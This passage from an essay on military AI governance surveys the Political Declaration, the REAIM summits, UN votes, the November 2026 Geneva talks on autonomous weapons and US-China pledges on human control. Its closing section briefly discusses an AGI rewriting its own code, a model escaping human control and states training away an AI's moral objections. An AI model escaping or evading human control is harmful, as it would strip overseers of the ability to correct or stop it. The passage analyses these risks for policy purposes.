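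The sovereignty argument is harder to answer, because member states never gave the EU power over their armies. But it only explains why the EU doesn't regulate military AI. The Spanish parliament could still require the Spanish army to follow the same AI rules as the hospital.

### The Political Declaration, REAIM and the General Assembly

The law of war applies to AI as it does to any weapon. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Many states must also check that new weapons are legal, but they do this themselves and rarely publish the results.

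The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own principles. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revision dropped this. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding. Endorsing states meet to compare their work, but nobody inspects them.

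A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague that same month. More than 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. About 60 endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a new set of principles, and the United States and China were not among them. None of these texts is binding or provides for inspections. Major powers stopped endorsing the texts as they became more specific, though the change of government in Washington probably explains part of the decline.

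Resolutions of the UN General Assembly attract support from far more states, partly because they are recommendations and don't bind the states that support them. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against. A year later the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to these systems at every stage of their life. The United States had backed the first resolution on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a new one. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument on these weapons, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

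### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and bind the states that join them. States have discussed adding autonomous weapons for more than a decade. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

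The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements that new rules might contain, but not on whether the rules should be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States instead proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Because the convention works by consensus, any one state could block a decision.

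Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. Over the next two years, the experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said states would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, voluntary or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention.

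States that want a treaty could leave the convention and write one themselves, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. The United States never ratified that ban, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise and to count. A mine is recognisable on sight, but a software update could let a drone strike without the pilot's approval it previously needed. An inspector who looked only at the drone couldn't tell which version of the software it was running.

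### The United States and China

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had made such a statement together. The promise appeared in both governments' summaries of the meeting, not in a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other keeps it. It was easy to make because neither had said it wanted to let a machine launch its missiles.

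The next agreement came out of trade diplomacy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during economic talks in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up the channel. They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

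Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

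Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

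The first promise would probably require the Pentagon to change Directive 3000.09, which allows weapons to select targets by themselves, but the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave the choice of every target to a machine. China's version was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for China and the United States to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and does not limit it to military use.

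By early December no joint text had appeared, and no separate session of the dialogue had been reported. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who may build or seize an AGI

None of these agreements sets rules for how a state may develop an AGI, or forbids it to take over a company that has one. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so they don't cover an AGI that does research and rewrites its own code in a data centre. The Political Declaration comes closer because it covers military AI of all kinds. A state that had endorsed it would be expected to test a military AGI and be able to switch it off. But the declaration would still allow a sponsor to train away an AI's moral objections, which is what Yudkowsky feared.

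Civilian regulation could make a government takeover more attractive. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks, which the European Commission says can include a model escaping human control. If a European government seized such a model, withdrew it from sale and used it only for defence, those duties would probably lapse. Investment treaties might require the government to compensate foreign shareholders, but they generally allow a state to take property for a public purpose if it pays compensation.

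The US-China dialogue is the only one of these efforts explicitly aimed at superintelligence, and its plans, though modest, could be useful. An alert channel might stop one country from mistaking an accident in its data centre for sabotage by the other, a real danger in the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Sharing test methods could help each side trust the other's precautions. Sharing test results is riskier because they would reveal how capable each side's AI systems are, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous.

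The plans Bessent described include neither the ban on military use nor the international inspectors that Hibbard wanted in 2003, so each government would have to trust the other's account of what its military laboratories were building.
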